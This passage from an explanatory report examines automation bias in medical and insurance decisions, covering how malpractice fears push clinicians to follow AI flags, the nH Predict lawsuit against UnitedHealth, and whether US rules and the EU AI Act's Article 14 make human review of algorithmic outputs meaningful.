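Suppose a radiologist has weighed everything, including the software's flag, and puts the chance of a brain bleed at 3%. If missing a bleed is 20 times as bad as ordering an unnecessary follow-up scan, a scan is justified only when the risk is above about 5%, so the radiologist should clear this patient. But fear of a lawsuit might make missing a flagged bleed seem 40 times as bad. The threshold then falls to about 2.4%, and the radiologist orders the scan. The same radiologist would clear a patient with a 3% risk and no flag. The flag therefore affects the decision twice, by informing the radiologist's estimate of the risk and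 by adding to the fear of being sued over a miss.

This pressure mostly encourages clinicians to act on the software's flags. The radiology studies suggest that they have much less reason to follow the software when it finds nothing, because half of the participants still blamed a radiologist who missed the bleed when the AI had missed it too. Patients are also less likely to sue over an unnecessary scan than over a missed bleed. Penn State quotes the radiology researcher Grayson Baird, who says the serious consequences of disagreeing with AI lead to extra tests, which patients and the health system pay for.

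These incentives do not always favour deference, because a doctor who correctly rejects bad advice prevents the harm that would have led to a lawsuit. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor who is confident a recommendation would hurt the patient may have good reason to reject it, whatever jurors think. The incentives matter most in close cases, where the doctor's own evidence is weak.

The size of the effect in a real court is uncertain. Participants in these studies read a short description online, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial, although lawyers consider a jury's likely reaction when they negotiate.

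Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. The effect of such laws on deference would depend on their wording. A law that protected clinicians who followed wrong advice, but not those who mistakenly rejected correct advice, would strengthen the incentive to follow the software.

### Insurers' predictions of how long patients need care

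Employers can press reviewers more directly, through targets and discipline. The best-known American dispute concerns nH Predict, a program from naviHealth, part of UnitedHealth Group. The program estimates how long a patient will need nursing-home or similar care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth's staff decide how long the insurer will pay for that care.

In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the company used an algorithm's predictions of patients' length of stay to override doctors' judgement and disciplined employees who departed from those predictions. That month the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length.

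If that target applied to every patient, a reviewer could not add even one day to a predicted stay of 20 days. If it applied to the average across patients, a reviewer who gave one patient more days would have to give others fewer. In either case, staff would be agreeing with the program to meet the target, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they thought the prediction was right.

The families also allege that the program has a 90% error rate, because that share of appealed denials ended in the patient's favour. The error rate across all denials can't be inferred from appeals, because few patients appeal and those who do probably have stronger cases than the rest.

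UnitedHealth denies that it uses the program to make coverage decisions. It says the prediction helps staff, families and care providers plan a patient's care, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the insurance plan.

In February 2025, the judge dismissed five of the seven claims, largely because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. The families could continue with claims that the company broke its contract and its duty to act in good faith. The judge decided only which claims could go ahead and made no finding about whether employees had to follow the prediction.

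A US Senate subcommittee examined similar practices at three large insurers. Its October 2024 report found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The company was automating more of its reviews during this period, but the increase does not show that reviewers deferred to nH Predict, because stricter criteria or a different mix of requests could also have raised the rate.

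### American and European rules

In February 2024, the US agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end payment based on that prediction alone. They must also consider each patient's condition. This rules out automatic denials, but an insurer could formally comply while its reviewers accepted almost every prediction.

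The FDA's January 2026 guidance explains when decision-support software counts as a medical device. US law does not count some programs as devices if clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so need not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The guidance warns of automation bias but does not require hospitals to check that their doctors carry out the review.

Explaining an alert may achieve little if clinicians don't have time to read the explanation. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* found that competing demands limited clinicians' use of the screen that showed the factors behind an alert.

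The European Union's AI Act refers to automation bias by name. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

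The 2024 Act set August 2026 as the start date for its rules on many high-risk uses, including emergency triage and decisions about public benefits, and August 2027 for those on AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Article 14 may therefore apply to a particular system later than the original timetable indicates.

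### Whether a required reviewer will judge independently

Awareness of automation bias is already common. In Darla and colleagues' survey, 79% of clinicians agreed that over-reliance on AI endangers patients. Flawed advice still misled the physicians in Pakistan after their 20 hours of training. Awareness may help, but a reviewer can be aware of the bias without knowing which recommendation is wrong.

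Authority to override a score is more useful if reviewers have their own evidence and can easily act on it. Allegheny County's hotline workers could check a score against the family's records, but they needed a supervisor's approval to close a case labelled for investigation. Manual checks at the Dutch tax authority did not prevent discrimination.

The law could require more than a person's presence. Regulators could ask how long reviewers spend on each case, what they can see besides the score, and whether overriding it creates extra work or counts against them. An insurer with a target of 1% would have trouble answering the last question, even if a qualified person signed every decision.

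Without such conditions, a required reviewer may mainly serve as someone to blame. Bettelheim quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who argue that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people assume the operator controls the technology. The researchers noted that people consistently held physicians more liable than the companies that sell AI, the health systems that adopt it, or the regulators.
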